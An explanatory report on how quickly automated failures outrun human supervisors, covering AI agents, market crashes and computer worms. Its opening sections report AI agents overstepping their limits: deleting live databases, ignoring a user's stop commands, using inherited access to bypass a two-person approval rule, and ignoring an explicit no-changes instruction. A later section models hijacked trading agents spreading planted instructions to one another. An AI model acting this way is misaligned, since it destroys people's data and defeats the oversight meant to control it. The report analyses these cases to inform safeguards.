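An agent in Cursor, a programming tool, was doing a routine job in a test environment for the software company PocketOS when it deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. It used a digital key issued for managing internet domains that also allowed it to delete live data. The deletion took about nine seconds, leaving people almost no chance to intervene.

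The other case happened more slowly. A director of alignment at Meta, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, watched an agent called OpenClaw begin to delete her email inbox in bulk. She noticed at once, understood what was happening, and needed nobody's permission to intervene because the account was hers. But the agent kept running despite the stop commands she sent from her phone, and she had to get to her computer to end the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. The first three steps of her response took almost no time, but she lost the emails because her first attempt at the fourth step, stopping the agent, failed.

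### Why a person "in the loop" may be unable to act

Organisations often promise to keep a person "in the loop" of an automated system, but the phrase covers two jobs. An approver has to agree before the system acts, so in principle they have unlimited time. A supervisor watches the system act and can interrupt it, but has only the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm.

Reaction time is rarely the main limit on a supervisor. People can press a button about a quarter of a second after a signal they expect, far less than nine seconds. But in that time a supervisor at PocketOS would also have had to read the agent's command, realise that it would reach the live database and not a test copy, and find the means to stop it. Wang and colleagues argue that the important variable is how much an agent does between check-ins with a person, and whoever sets up the agent decides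 that. If an agent reports only when it has finished, reacting faster does not help a supervisor stop it.

Attention is a bigger problem, because automated systems work properly most of the time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) concluded from experiments with people watching for rare signals that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The paper also pointed out that operators lose the practice they need when a system is automated, but still have to take over when conditions are most difficult. A more reliable system can therefore leave its supervisor less prepared for a failure.

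A Tesla driver who died in a 2016 crash had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. Autopilot steered the car but required the driver to supervise it. It was on for 37 of the 41 minutes of his last journey, until the car drove under a lorry crossing the road. In that time he had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, although the car gave him seven visual and six audible warnings. Wang and colleagues count this as reliance that built up over months of good performance. It is a single case, but it fits Bainbridge's argument closely and suggests that warnings alone may not restore attention after it has lapsed.

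Approvers have a different weakness, which is habit. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who check automated recommendations come to accept them without the scrutiny the check was meant to provide. This habit forms easily when dangerous requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and an approver handles a hundred a day, they will see a dangerous one about once every ten working days, and they could approve everything unread and be right 99.9% of the time. They may not find out about their mistakes until much later, if at all. Asking for approval more often makes this worse, since each request then gets less attention.

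An AI system may also bypass human approval. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) assigned a bug to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it avoid the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and an AWS service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The two-person rule would have worked only if the system had treated the agent differently from the engineer.

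Instructions given in advance are weaker still. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a business's live database after the founder had told it to make no changes. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent weighs a ban in its instructions against its other instructions, so the ban may not stop it. They want users to have more controls between approving every step and letting the agent run until it finishes, including automatic limits that work when nobody is watching.

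Most research on supervision has been on trained operators of machines with fixed functions, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The problems are probably worse for an ordinary user who gives an agent an open-ended task in everyday language, because the user has less training and the agent can fail in more ways. But the user can usually take longer to decide than a driver approaching a lorry, because software can pause. Pausing before deleting a database, for example, delays an agent by a few minutes.

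## Crashes in automated markets

The best-documented crashes in automated markets were very fast but did limited damage, which makes these markets a difficult case for the claim that fast domains will fail first. An exchange can pause a whole market, much as a programmer can pause an agent.

### The flash crash, minute by minute

The futures contract at the centre of the crash of 6 May 2010 is called the E-mini, and its value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote at length from the report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which gives this order of events in New York time:

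- 2:32 p.m. In a nervous market with few buyers, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.
- 2:32 to 2:45. The program sells about 35,000 of them. At first there are enough buyers, including high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Other firms buy the futures and sell the matching shares, which carries the selling into the stock market.
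- 2:45:28. Buyers' waiting orders have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic stop halts trading in the contract.
- 2:45:33. Trading resumes. Prices steady and soon begin to rise.
- 2:40 to 3:00. In more than 300 individual shares and funds, over 20,000 trades go through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.
- 3:08. The E-mini is almost back where it began, and most shares have returned to sensible prices.

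The fund company already owned shares and wanted protection in case they fell. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the company could have sold the contracts in one block, handed the job to a broker or managed the sale itself. Instead it used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule can create a feedback loop, because when computers trade the same contracts back and forth, volume rises without any new buyers and the program sells faster into a weakening market. A person managing the sale would probably have slowed down.

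The halt was automatic and came 13 and a half minutes after the trigger. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade, and the exchange then reopened the contract with an auction, as it does each morning. This gave buyers time to come back. But the halt covered only the futures. Many small investors had standing orders to sell their shares if the price dropped to a set level, and these orders took effect when hardly anyone was buying. Some shares therefore kept falling for several minutes after the futures had steadied.

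According to the regulators' report, the exchanges and FINRA, which supervises American brokers, agreed after the close to cancel the trades that were at least 60% away from the earlier price. An investor who had sold at half the earlier price therefore had to bear the loss.

### The dispute over the cause

The CFTC and SEC staffs blamed the large sale and other automated traders' reaction to it. Kirilenko and colleagues tested part of this account using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which showed the account on each side. They used the three ordinary days before the crash to pick out intermediaries, the accounts that traded during the day without building up large positions. They classed the most active intermediaries as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers, then examined how both groups traded during the crash.

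During the crash, the High Frequency Traders behaved as they had on the three days before, tending to buy in the seconds when prices rose and sell when prices fell. The Market Makers changed their behaviour. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund company was selling 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues take this as support for the theory that a market can crash without any bad news when someone sells more than the intermediaries can hold.

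If that is right, every program was working normally and there was no faulty one to switch off, so only a measure that stopped them all at once could work.

The study does not settle the question. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of it, so the two are not independent, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Traders can also do harm in unusual conditions without changing their behaviour. *HFTs and Flash Events* (Laly, 2019) summarises work by Bellia and colleagues on 65 crashes in 37 leading French shares during 2013. They found that high-frequency traders triggered about 70% of the crashes, sold more heavily near the bottom and kept selling during the recovery. Those crashes averaged only 1.58%, however, so they may be a poor guide to the 2010 crash.

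Others doubt that the fund company's sale was enough to cause the crash. Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that the seller never submitted orders that would execute immediately against waiting buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the orders were of that kind. But according to Laly, they also concluded that the fund company could not have caused the crash alone. They suggest that the usual link between the prices of the futures and of a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down.

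The timing of the sale supports them. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that one firm did nothing but sell from 2:32 to 2:51. If this was the fund company and it finished its sale, it sold the last 40,000 contracts in under six minutes after the halt. That was almost three times as fast as before, yet the price was recovering. This would mean that the effect of its selling depended heavily on whether the market had buyers.

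The final findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) are dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash. The response would have come far too late if it had depended on a diagnosis.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost control of its software for 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traced the failure to a single server. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

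Knight's order router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until the customer had all the shares. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function relied on a counter to know when an order was complete, and in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting the function. In July 2012 Knight replaced the old function with new code and reused the switch that had turned on the old function. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

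From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and the old function. The e-mails were not designed as alarms, and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the switch started the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders long after customers had their shares.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed buyers about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

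Trades and eventual losses grew at a roughly steady rate, averaging about 89,000 trades and $10 million per minute. At that rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

Staff were present throughout, and at the opening senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position was coming from.

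Knight's staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, because incoming orders then started the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for serious incidents, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

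Knight's staff noticed the problem almost at once and could have stopped it simply by cutting the connection, but they looked for the cause first. A 45-minute response is short by the standards of computer security, where intruders can go unnoticed for months, but Knight was losing $10 million a minute. The loss took the company to the edge of bankruptcy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The fine was the first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

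Knight could have treated an earlier failure as a warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could also send bad orders unchecked.

### Price spikes too short for a person

A person could have stopped Knight's router, but many smaller price jumps end before anyone could notice them. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues claimed that markets behave differently at these speeds. They had described their method in a 2012 preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*.

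Researchers searched American share prices recorded to the millisecond for sudden crashes and spikes. To count as a crash, a price had to tick down at least ten times in a row and fall more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was a rise that met the same thresholds. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 14 per trading day across all the stocks. The data ran from January 2006 to February 2011, according to *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release. Shorter events were more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100–200 milliseconds as 900–1,000.

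Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size made an event rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down once they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. The researchers concluded that on timescales shorter than this, the market changes from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone.

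Their explanation is a model of crowding. N traders watch the most recent price moves, recorded as a string of m ups and downs, and pick from 2^(m+1) strategies. The important number is

η = 2^(m+1)/N,

the number of strategies per trader. When η is well above 1, few traders share a strategy and most of their trades cancel out, so price swings grow roughly with the square root of N. When η is below 1, many traders use the same strategy and act together, so swings grow in proportion to N. With 100 times as many traders, swings are about 10 times as large in the diverse market and 100 times as large in the crowded one. Programs that act in milliseconds have to be simple and use little past information, which makes m small. Johnson and colleagues therefore place them in the crowded market.

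The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because they show prices and not who was trading. The claim that machines crowding together caused these events, which were faster than people can react, rests on the model and on the match with human reaction times. The preprint acknowledges that other explanations might exist and that data on traders' identities might be needed to tell them apart. The team was more confident in the press release, where it ruled out regulations and mistaken trades as causes and Johnson spoke of "predatory trading".

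*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), which covers the four most volatile months between 2006 and 2011, instead attributes the crashes to regulation and the way American trading is split among many exchanges. Regulations protect only the best price at each exchange. A trader can use a special type of order to take all those best prices at once, and the rest of a large order can then trade at much worse prices on one exchange even if better ones remain elsewhere.

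*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) puts more weight on thin trading. It applied almost the same counting rule to 100 heavily traded stocks and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. In many events, a single jump in the best available price accounted for nearly all of the 0.8%. Jumps tended to be larger when there was less trading, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before an event. Most events came just after the market opened at 9:30 or closed at 4:00, when there are few waiting orders. Any trader, human or machine, can withdraw an order or place one too large for the market to absorb.

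This reading is more persuasive because it rests on conditions that Henrichs and colleagues measured before each event. But they lacked full records of waiting orders and don't rule out other mechanisms. The increase since 2014 is also uneven. On 28 January 2021 alone they counted 492 events, 444 of them in American Airlines, as traders who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back.

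Whatever their cause, these thousands of events were all too fast for people to respond to. Yet almost all were small jumps in a single share that stopped by themselves when the price reached the next willing buyer or seller, so speed alone did not make them uncontained. Johnson and colleagues noticed that the ten most affected stocks were all financial institutions and suggested a link with the 2008 banking crisis. But bank shares were under unusual strain in those years for other reasons, so the coincidence is weak evidence that tiny crashes add up to large ones.

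### Trading agents built on language models

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Newer ones use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to decide what to buy and sell. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a September preprint, reviews 15 published designs. None describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to answer. Seven come with code, and none of that code enforces a loss limit outside the model.

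Wang and Saxena then measured how three models trade. Each model owned 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold in response to 108 market descriptions, which it received three times each. Some descriptions included an unsourced headline claiming that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek's and Google's models sold in every such case, and OpenAI's sold in 77% of them. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all their shares.

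These decisions drove a simulated market in one stock worth $100. Up to 800 agents each made a decision every four minutes, the speed Wang and Saxena had measured for a popular trading design. The other participants were "value traders", who bought whenever the price fell below $100 and sold whenever it rose above it. Wang and Saxena called any fall of at least 5% a flash crash.

A fake headline caused one in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200 and every run from 300 upwards. They also simulated a crash like that of 2010, which took the price down 9.2% without any agents. This table gives the average deepest fall when agents were present:

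| Number of agents | DeepSeek | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 | 17.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| 800 | 23.7% | 11.6% | 9.2% |

The often-quoted result, in which the crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%, is the worst among three models. DeepSeek's model sold when prices were falling and its position had already lost money, and OpenAI's ignored price changes that came without news. When Wang and Saxena added the trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks, DeepSeek agents still deepened the crash to 12.9%. The pause never started in the headline runs because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

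An agent that takes four minutes to make each decision is very slow by market standards and slower than many people. Hundreds of agents cause the damage in the simulation by reading the same news and selling everything within one cycle. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13% of runs. Speed also matters, since agents that decided every minute deepened the 2010-style crash to 35.9%.

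The simulation probably makes recovery look too easy. The stock's true value never changes during the main tests, and the value traders always return to buy, whereas in 2010 buyers nearly disappeared. The simulated market is also small, and the number of agents needed for a crash rises in proportion to market depth. However, Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 agents would be only about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026.

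They also studied, separately from the market, how one hijacked agent could spread its instructions to others. Suppose k agents read each message and each reader obeys it and passes it on with probability p. One agent then infects

R = k × p

others on average. The outbreak can grow only if R is above 1, the same threshold as for a worm whose machines defenders block one at a time. The chance q that it dies out satisfies

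q = (1 − p + pq)^k,

because each of the k readers must either ignore the message, with probability 1 − p, or pass it on and start a chain that itself dies out, with probability pq. For the most resistant model in their comparison p was 10.7%. With ten readers per message R is 1.07, and an outbreak has a 14% chance of taking hold. With 20 readers the chance is 85%.

These figures are upper estimates, because p measures how often a model obeys a planted instruction, and some models that obey would not pass it on. The formula gives the chance that something spreads but not its doubling time, which depends on how often agents read their messages.

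Isolating the hijacked agent would not stop a market cascade, because the other agents are responding to a real fall in price. Wang and Saxena cite Danielsson and colleagues, who argue that AI can destabilise the financial system by making it magnify its own swings even more. Reliance on a few similar models would make this worse, because banks and funds that reach the same conclusion at the same time will all try to sell. The Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown.

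### Why the damage stayed limited

Knight bore most of the losses itself. Some other traders got worse prices that morning and some got better ones. Knight had barely enough money to cover its losses. If the error had lasted a few more hours, or the company had been smaller, the losses would have fallen on the firms on the other side of its trades.

Exchanges could cancel trades in 2010 before anyone had been paid because money and shares changed hands three business days after a trade. American shares have settled after one business day since May 2024, which leaves less time to cancel. Cancellation can also discourage people from buying in a crash, when the market needs buyers. A trader who buys shares cheaply and resells them at a normal price owes shares they no longer have if the first trade is cancelled, and traders who fear this may stay away. Exchanges also don't cancel every mistaken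 trade, and Knight bore its loss because enough of its trades stood.

The 2010 pause in E-mini trading worked well partly because the E-mini trades on only one exchange. Shares trade in many places, where selling continued. A pause also works only if someone wants to buy when it ends. In May 2010, American companies were worth about as much at 3:00 p.m. as at 2:30 p.m., so buyers had good reason to return.

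A bank run lacks most of these protections. The bank can't cancel a withdrawal once it has paid the depositor. A run can also cause the failure that depositors fear, because a bank lends out most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone at once, so it is sensible to withdraw early even if the bank was sound. Closing the bank stops the withdrawals but locks up money that people need for wages and rent, and it may frighten customers of other banks. Silicon Valley Bank announced losses on 8 March 2023, and regulators closed it on 10 March. Protecting the remaining customers took a government guarantee of all the bank's deposits two days later.

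Falling prices can do similar damage when they force sales. Investors who have borrowed must sell when their holdings lose value, which lowers prices further and forces others to sell. Wang and Saxena note that such spirals helped turn losses on American mortgages into the 2007–2008 crisis. They also produced a small version in their simulation by giving each agent a rule to sell everything after a 3% loss. With that rule, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks.

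Cryptocurrency markets combine several of these weaknesses. Transfers on a blockchain, the shared public ledger that records them, are final and go through within seconds. The programs that handle trades there often can't be altered once they are running, so nobody may be able to pause them. A company that runs a crypto exchange can halt trading there but not elsewhere. The lack of a single operator who can stop the whole market is a bigger problem than round-the-clock trading. The E-mini already traded 24 hours a day in 2010, apart from a 15-minute maintenance break, but one operator could stop it.

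## Computer worms that spread without human help

A worm usually has no operator who can pause it, because its copies run on machines with thousands of separate owners. In 2001, the number of machines infected by Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes, which gave people several hours to react. Slammer gave them about two minutes in January 2003. In May 2017, WannaCry spread for hours before a researcher stopped it, at first without realizing he had. In June 2017, NotPetya spread through the computers of the shipping company Maersk in seven minutes. Microsoft had published patches for flaws that Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya exploited before each outbreak began.

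### Slammer

Slammer began to spread among computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak from probes to monitored addresses, the method used earlier for Code Red. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The same team's first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, about 260 times shorter than Code Red's.

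The formula for worms that probe random addresses gives nearly the same answer. Early in the outbreak each infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second on average, and the team counted about 75,000 victims. The doubling time should then be

T = 0.693 × 2^32 / (4,000 × 75,000) ≈ 10 seconds.

For the worm to double every 8.5 seconds, about 88,000 machines would have had to be vulnerable. That number is plausible, because a programming mistake kept many copies of the worm from ever probing the monitored addresses, and Moore and colleagues treat their count as a minimum.

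At its early pace, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or two minutes and 20 seconds. After about three minutes, however, its copies were sending more than 55 million probes a second, and growth slowed because parts of the internet could not carry any more traffic. About 14,000 machines could have sent that many probes at the early rate, so by then the copies were competing with each other for capacity. Even at that rate, the average internet address received a probe every 78 seconds, and the worm infected most of the remaining vulnerable machines within minutes, leaving it few new targets.

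Network operators reacted quickly by human standards, and many sites were filtering out the worm's messages within an hour. Conditions for filtering were ideal because the messages were easy to recognise and few important services used the same channel. But almost every vulnerable machine was already infected, so the filters only relieved congestion. In the containment simulations, a worm about this fast left only two minutes to start filtering. Moore and colleagues say that if Slammer had attacked a service everyone needs, such as the web, filtering could have done more harm than the worm.

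Slammer had no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing cancelled flights, cash machine failures and trouble with the data-entry terminals of the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington. Moore and colleagues believe that a destructive version would have been far worse. They also note that people could detect the worm because it never stopped probing. If it had stopped after ten minutes, they say, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. Their record of the response covers 12 hours, which is too short to show how long owners took to clean and patch their machines.

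### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. Unlike most ransomware, it also copied itself between Windows machines. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, on the effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

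The outbreak took place on Friday, 12 May 2017. The following timeline, in British time, combines the auditor's findings with MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), a first-hand account by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins:

- About 9:00 a.m. The worm starts to spread.
- Late morning. The first NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, report problems.
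- 1:06 p.m. The emergency team at NHS England, which oversees the trusts, hears of the attack.
- 2:30 p.m. Hutchins, who is on holiday, comes home from lunch and sees reports from across the country. He gets a copy of the worm, notices that it tries to contact a web address that nobody owns, and registers the address himself.
- 4:00 p.m. NHS England declares a national major incident.
- About 6:30 p.m. Hutchins learns that registering the address has stopped the worm.
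- 6:45 p.m. NHS England takes charge of the health service's response.

Each copy of WannaCry first tried to reach this address. If it got no answer, it locked the computer's files and looked for other machines to infect. Once Hutchins owned the address, every copy that could reach it got an answer and shut itself down.

The auditor says this happened in the evening, but by 6:23 p.m. Hutchins had already registered the address and published a live map of infections. WannaCry therefore spread freely for between five and a half and nine and a half hours. If it started on one machine, it took 17 or 18 doublings to reach 200,000, which implies an average doubling time of roughly 20 to 30 minutes. The true time would be longer if the attackers released the worm on many machines at once. The estimate is close to Code Red's doubling time and more than a hundred times longer than Slammer's.

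### How much was luck

Hutchins's job was to track networks of infected computers. He did this partly by registering the unclaimed addresses they tried to contact, which let him count the victims and warn them. This was routine work, and he had registered several thousand addresses in the previous year. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that the practice is so common that somebody was bound to register WannaCry's address.

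Hutchins, however, stopped the worm by luck, since he had expected only to measure the outbreak. An employee who examined the code at first told him that the registration had triggered the ransomware. He learned otherwise from another researcher's post and confirmed it by infecting his own test machine. The worm's author may have included the address as an emergency stop. Hutchins thinks it was a clumsy attempt to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer for any address, even one that nobody owns. Under either explanation, people could stop the worm only because its author had chosen to include the address.

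The fix also needed upkeep. On 15 May a new version appeared that checked a different address, which the security company Check Point had to register, according to Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017). Connecticut College's *The Attack* describes how Hutchins spent weeks protecting his address from people who tried to knock it offline with junk traffic. He had warned on the first weekend that the attackers could remove the check.

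WannaCry's file locking was contained that Friday, but the worm may never have stopped spreading. In 2017 Hutchins wrote that he had prevented the spread. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he says that registering the address stopped the ransomware but that the worm is still spreading, and he estimates that it has reached 3–16 million computers. One possible explanation is that some copies can't reach the address or no longer check it.

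### What the health service did

The planned response did very little to slow the worm. By the time NHS England took charge, Hutchins had already registered the address. The Department of Health had a plan for a cyber attack but had never tested it locally, so trusts didn't know whom to tell, and some called the police. Many trusts had lost their e-mail or switched it off, so staff shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones.

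At least 80 of England's 236 trusts suffered disruption, but only 34 reported that the worm had locked their devices. Of the other 46, some had switched off their systems because they received no central advice in time, and others depended on an infected trust for records or test results. The defensive shutdowns may well have been sensible, but they also caused patients to lose appointments.

Across England, the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, including operations, and at least 139 urgent referrals for possible cancer. Five trusts sent emergency patients elsewhere. Trusts reported no cases of harm to patients, though this doesn't prove there were none. NHS England ended the incident a week after it began.

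The NHS could have avoided all of this. Microsoft had published the patch in March. On 17 March, eight weeks before the attack, and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, which ran the service's national computer systems, asked trusts to install it. But it had no power to make them do so, and nobody checked whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most of the infected NHS machines ran a version of Windows for which the patch was available. Trusts could not update some medical equipment themselves, such as scanners with an older version of Windows built in, and had to rely on the makers. But the auditor found that properly managed firewalls, which control the traffic entering a network, would have protected even trusts that had not patched anything.

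After the outbreak began, staff worked through the weekend to install patches before offices reopened on Monday, when they expected a second wave. By Sunday evening, 44% of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches. Hutchins's accident gave staff the weekend to do this, though they could have installed the patches in March.

### NotPetya

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, the eve of a national holiday in Ukraine (Shields, 2022, *NotPetya Malware Attack*). It demanded a ransom, but paying was useless. According to HYPR, a security company, the number identifying each victim was random, so the attackers couldn't have known whose files to unlock. Victims without clean backups lost their data.

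Maersk has given the most detailed account of the attack. Computer Weekly quotes Adam Banks, then the company's head of technology, as saying that the worm infected 55,000 users' computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes and then "basically ran out of things to infect". If it started on one machine, the number of infected machines doubled about 16 times, or once every 26 seconds on average. The seven-minute figure comes from the company itself, whereas Slammer's speed was measured by outsiders.

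It took Maersk several hours to establish the cause, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview* reports that staff also switched off every computer in the company, which took more than two hours. That was at least 17 times as long as the worm had needed. Maersk had authority over its whole network, much like the exchange that paused the E-mini in 2010, but its shutdown was still far too slow because people had to carry it out.

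### How an attack on Ukraine reached the world

The worm got into Maersk through software for filing Ukrainian taxes, according to BTW Media. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed Russia for the attack, as Meyer (2018) reports in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*. Such software gives an attacker a precise way to reach Ukrainian businesses, but foreign companies that pay Ukrainian taxes need it too. Multinationals often connect their offices in one network, so once the worm was on a computer in the Ukrainian office, it could reach offices abroad as easily as nearby ones.

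Patching alone would not have been a complete defence against NotPetya. A Columbia SIPA (2022) case study describes the attack as a combination of two hacking tools, one of them stolen from the US National Security Agency. The March patch fixed the flaw that the stolen tool exploited, but it did not protect against the other tool.

The damage then spread through trade. Maersk's chairman, quoted in iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*, said that the company shipped about a fifth of the world's containers and that one of its ships, carrying 10,000 to 20,000 of them, reached a port every 15 minutes. At that rate, about 960 ships arrived during the ten days when staff had to work without computers. Maersk never lost control of its vessels, but customers, ports, truckers and freight forwarders had costs of their own, even if the worm never infected their machines.

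The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. Shields attributes it to the White House, and HYPR attributes it to Tom Bossert, who was the president's homeland security adviser during the attack. Because it is an official's estimate and not an audited total, it is best treated as an order of magnitude. Maersk put its own loss at $250–300 million, so a $10 billion total would equal 33 to 40 losses of that size.

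Even Maersk's loss is uncertain. The $250–300 million was mostly lost business in July and August. In 2025 Banks put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, not counting lost revenue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). If Banks is right, the lower figure can't be complete.

### Rebuilding Maersk

The worm destroyed 49,000 laptops at Maersk, about 3,500 of its 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of its 1,200 applications, Computer Weekly reports. Banks's server counts are inconsistent, perhaps because they cover different kinds of machine. The company reopened its main applications within a week, and *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017) reported at the time that all its systems were back. Maersk's chairman said the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, which he said would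 normally take six months. Banks said in 2025 that full recovery took three months. The recovery time depends on whether one counts from the attack to the first bookings, to working computers or to normal business.

Luck also helped Maersk recover. Banks said a power cut in Lagos shortened the recovery by up to four weeks, presumably because the worm could not reach equipment that was off. Maersk could also hire help and buy tens of thousands of machines at short notice, which most companies could not do.

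### Before, during and after an outbreak

The table's doubling times for WannaCry and NotPetya are rough estimates that assume each worm started from a single machine.

| | Slammer | WannaCry | NotPetya at Maersk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 8.5 seconds | 20–30 minutes | 26 seconds |
| Length of the main outbreak | 10 minutes | 5.5–9.5 hours | 7 minutes |
| Victims | At least 75,000 machines | Over 200,000 machines | 62,000 machines |
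| What stopped growth | Congestion, then saturation | Registration of a web address | Saturation |
| Main human response | Filters within an hour | Registration, then patching over a weekend | Shutdown in over two hours |
| Recovery | Not measured | One week for the NHS emergency | Ten days to rebuild, three months in full |

Nothing people did during the Slammer and NotPetya outbreaks reduced the number of infections by much, and responding somewhat faster would not have helped. Slammer's infections doubled in under nine seconds, and the worm needed only 16 doublings to complete its spread, so operators who started filtering after ten minutes would have done little better than those who took an hour.

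Marcus Hutchins prevented a lot of damage by registering a web address that stopped the WannaCry worm from spreading. The worm had locked more than 200,000 computers by then and could potentially have reached millions. The north and the Midlands and East had 29 of the 34 infected NHS trusts, which NHS England believes is because the worm reached them before the registration. But WannaCry was slow enough for Hutchins to interrupt, whereas an outbreak at the speed of the Slammer worm would have been over before he got up that morning. All copies of WannaCry also depended on that one address, which anyone could buy without permission.

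*Machine Speed is a lie* argues that defenders should stop trying to outrun attackers, because the most reliable defences are in place before an attack starts. It points out that most computers in an organisation rarely need to connect to each other directly, so network barriers between them would cause little disruption. It also recommends that systems isolate a machine automatically after certain alarms. Separating networks slows even worms that nobody knows about, whereas a patch works only against a known flaw.

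But prevention also has drawbacks, which explains why so many organisations put it off. Banks said that Maersk could not lock up its data, because information has to travel with the cargo. A hospital that isolates an old scanner has to find another way to get the images to doctors. The benefits of prevention are also hard to measure. About 200 English trusts did not report locked devices on 12 May 2017. Patches or firewalls protected some of them, but the worm may not have reached others before Hutchins registered the address.

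These three worms are famous because prevention failed, so they make interruption look rarer than it is. Outbreaks that end early attract little attention, and Hutchins registered thousands of addresses in a year partly to find ways of disabling malicious programs. Slower programs give people more chances to stop them. Emotet, which spread through convincing e-mails sent from its victims' accounts, had infected 1.6 million systems when an international police operation took it down in January 2021. It was not strictly a worm, because it needed people to open those e-mails. Hutchins had already been following it on the morning of the WannaCry attack, almost four years before the takedown.

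## AI agents and AI-driven worms

The Slammer and WannaCry worms carried fixed instructions, and each copy repeated them as fast as its machine and the network allowed. An AI agent has to work out each action, so it may spread from machine to machine much more slowly than an ordinary worm, even though it can finish a single step much faster than a person.

### How fast AI failures have moved

It is easy to confuse how long one harmful action takes, how long the whole campaign lasts, and how long people take to discover it.

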